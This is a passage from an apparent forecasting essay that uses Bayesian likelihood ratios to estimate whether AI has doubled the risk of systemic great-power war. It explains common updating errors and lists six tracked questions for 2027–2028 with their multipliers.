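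Belief in the AI hypothesis has nearly doubled, but the annual forecast of war has risen by only a fifth. Over ten years, the chance of at least one systemic war rises from 23 to 26 percent. Further evidence for this hypothesis cannot raise the annual forecast above 4 percent, which is the risk if the hypothesis is true. A forecaster who wants to raise it to 10 percent has to argue for a fivefold rise in risk, a different hypothesis that needs its own prior.

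The absence of the sign is also evidence. If the sign had a 60 percent chance of appearing with doubled risk and a 20 percent chance otherwise, its absence is half as likely with doubled risk (40 percent against 80). The estimated probability that the risk has doubled should then fall from 30 to 18 percent, and the annual forecast to about 2.4 percent.

### How likelihood ratios go wrong

The likelihood ratio of 3 in this example is invented, as are nearly all likelihood ratios in this field, because nobody has observed a set of worlds in which AI doubled the risk of war. A forecaster can at least try other values. A ratio of 1.5 would give an annual forecast of 2.8 percent, and a ratio of 5 would give 3.4 percent. The forecast rises modestly in both cases, but the estimated probability that AI has doubled the risk ranges from 39 to 68 percent.

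Double counting causes larger errors. Suppose someone reads about the chatbot's error over the Chinese ship, then the senators' letter, then three opinion articles. If they treat each as a separate sign with a ratio of 3, they multiply the odds by 243 and raise their belief from 30 to 99 percent. The correct multiplier is at most 3, because all five depend on one incident.

Signs with a common cause are harder to spot. If a quarrel over Taiwan usually leads China both to suspend military talks and to fly closer to American aircraft, the second sign adds little to the first. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the belief to 79 percent. If the second sign nearly always follows the first, whether or not AI has changed anything, the belief should stay near 56 percent. McCaslin and colleagues handled this by asking forecasters about combinations of answers to four questions,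 which shows how much each answer adds to the others.

People also notice the signs that appear and forget those that don't. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 percent probability that the risk of war has doubled, and watches ten independent signs. Each sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the risk has doubled and a 20 percent chance if it hasn't changed. Two appear, which is the expected number if the risk hasn't changed. Counting only those two gives a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of a doubling to 79 percent. Including the eight that didn't appear lowers the ratio to about 0.04 and the probability to 1.5 percent.

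A forecaster can guard against these mistakes by writing down both probabilities for each sign before the answer is known.

### Six questions to track

The questions below cover January 2027 to December 2028. The percentages are judgments, and readers can replace them and recalculate. Each multiplier applies to the odds that AI has doubled the rate of systemic war.

| Question | Public source | Chance of yes if doubled | Chance of yes if unchanged | Yes | No |
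|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a confrontation between American forces and Chinese or Russian forces kill at least one service member? | Defense ministries | 10% | 6% | × 1.7 | × 0.96 |
| 2. Does a great power accuse another of physically attacking its AI data centers or chip plants, outside a war? | Official statements | 4% | 1% | × 4 | × 0.97 |
| 3. Does an official auditor publish a test in which military reviewers caught at least 90% of errors planted in AI output? | Government Accountability Office, inspectors general | 10% | 15% | × 0.67 | × 1.06 |
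| 4. Have the United States, China and Russia all publicly promised human control of nuclear launches? | Government and UN documents | 15% | 20% | × 0.75 | × 1.06 |
| 5. After the first collision or death involving American and Chinese forces, do both confirm direct military contact within 48 hours? (Void if there is none.) | Defense ministries | 45% | 60% | × 0.75 | × 1.4 |
| 6. Does Uppsala count at least 12 conflicts between states in 2028? | Annual release, mid-2029 | 20% | 15% | × 1.3 | × 0.94 |

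A fatal clash gets a factor of less than 2 because several routes by which AI could cause war make disputes more likely to escalate without making them more common. An attack on a data center gets the largest factor because it closely fits the preventive route and has few other explanations. It is also the least likely event, so we will probably learn very little from the question.

The third question depends on militaries running the tests and letting someone publish the results. A good result would be direct evidence against misplaced trust in AI, but a lack of published results would be almost no evidence either way.

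The fourth is a narrower version of one by Williams and colleagues. Theirs requires all eight countries with declared nuclear weapons to make the promise, so North Korea alone could block it. The factor is small because a promise is easy to make, but Russia voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, so a change in its position would be informative.

Contact after a real collision would show whether officials answer when they are angry, which routine test calls can't show. The median expert in the nuclear survey thought a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 15 percent. Those figures are for a much more ambitious system, but they support the direction of the update.

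The Uppsala count was eight in 2025, so a count of 12 would be a clear rise. The factor is still small because most of the rise would probably come from smaller states.

A yes to the third, fourth or fifth question should lower the estimate. If the answers to all three were yes and the other three no, the estimated probability that AI had doubled the rate would fall from 30 to 12 percent, and the annual forecast from 2.6 to about 2.2 percent. If there were a fatal clash, no contact afterwards, 12 or more conflicts between states, and no reassuring answers to the other questions, the probability would rise to 59 percent and the forecast to 3.2 percent. Those figures may be too high, because the answers to the first and fifth questions could depend on the same collision.

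By these numbers, there is a slightly better than even chance that the answer to every question except the fifth will be no. If there were also no collision, the six answers together would leave the belief almost unchanged. Two years without a systemic war would lower it a little further, to about 29 percent.
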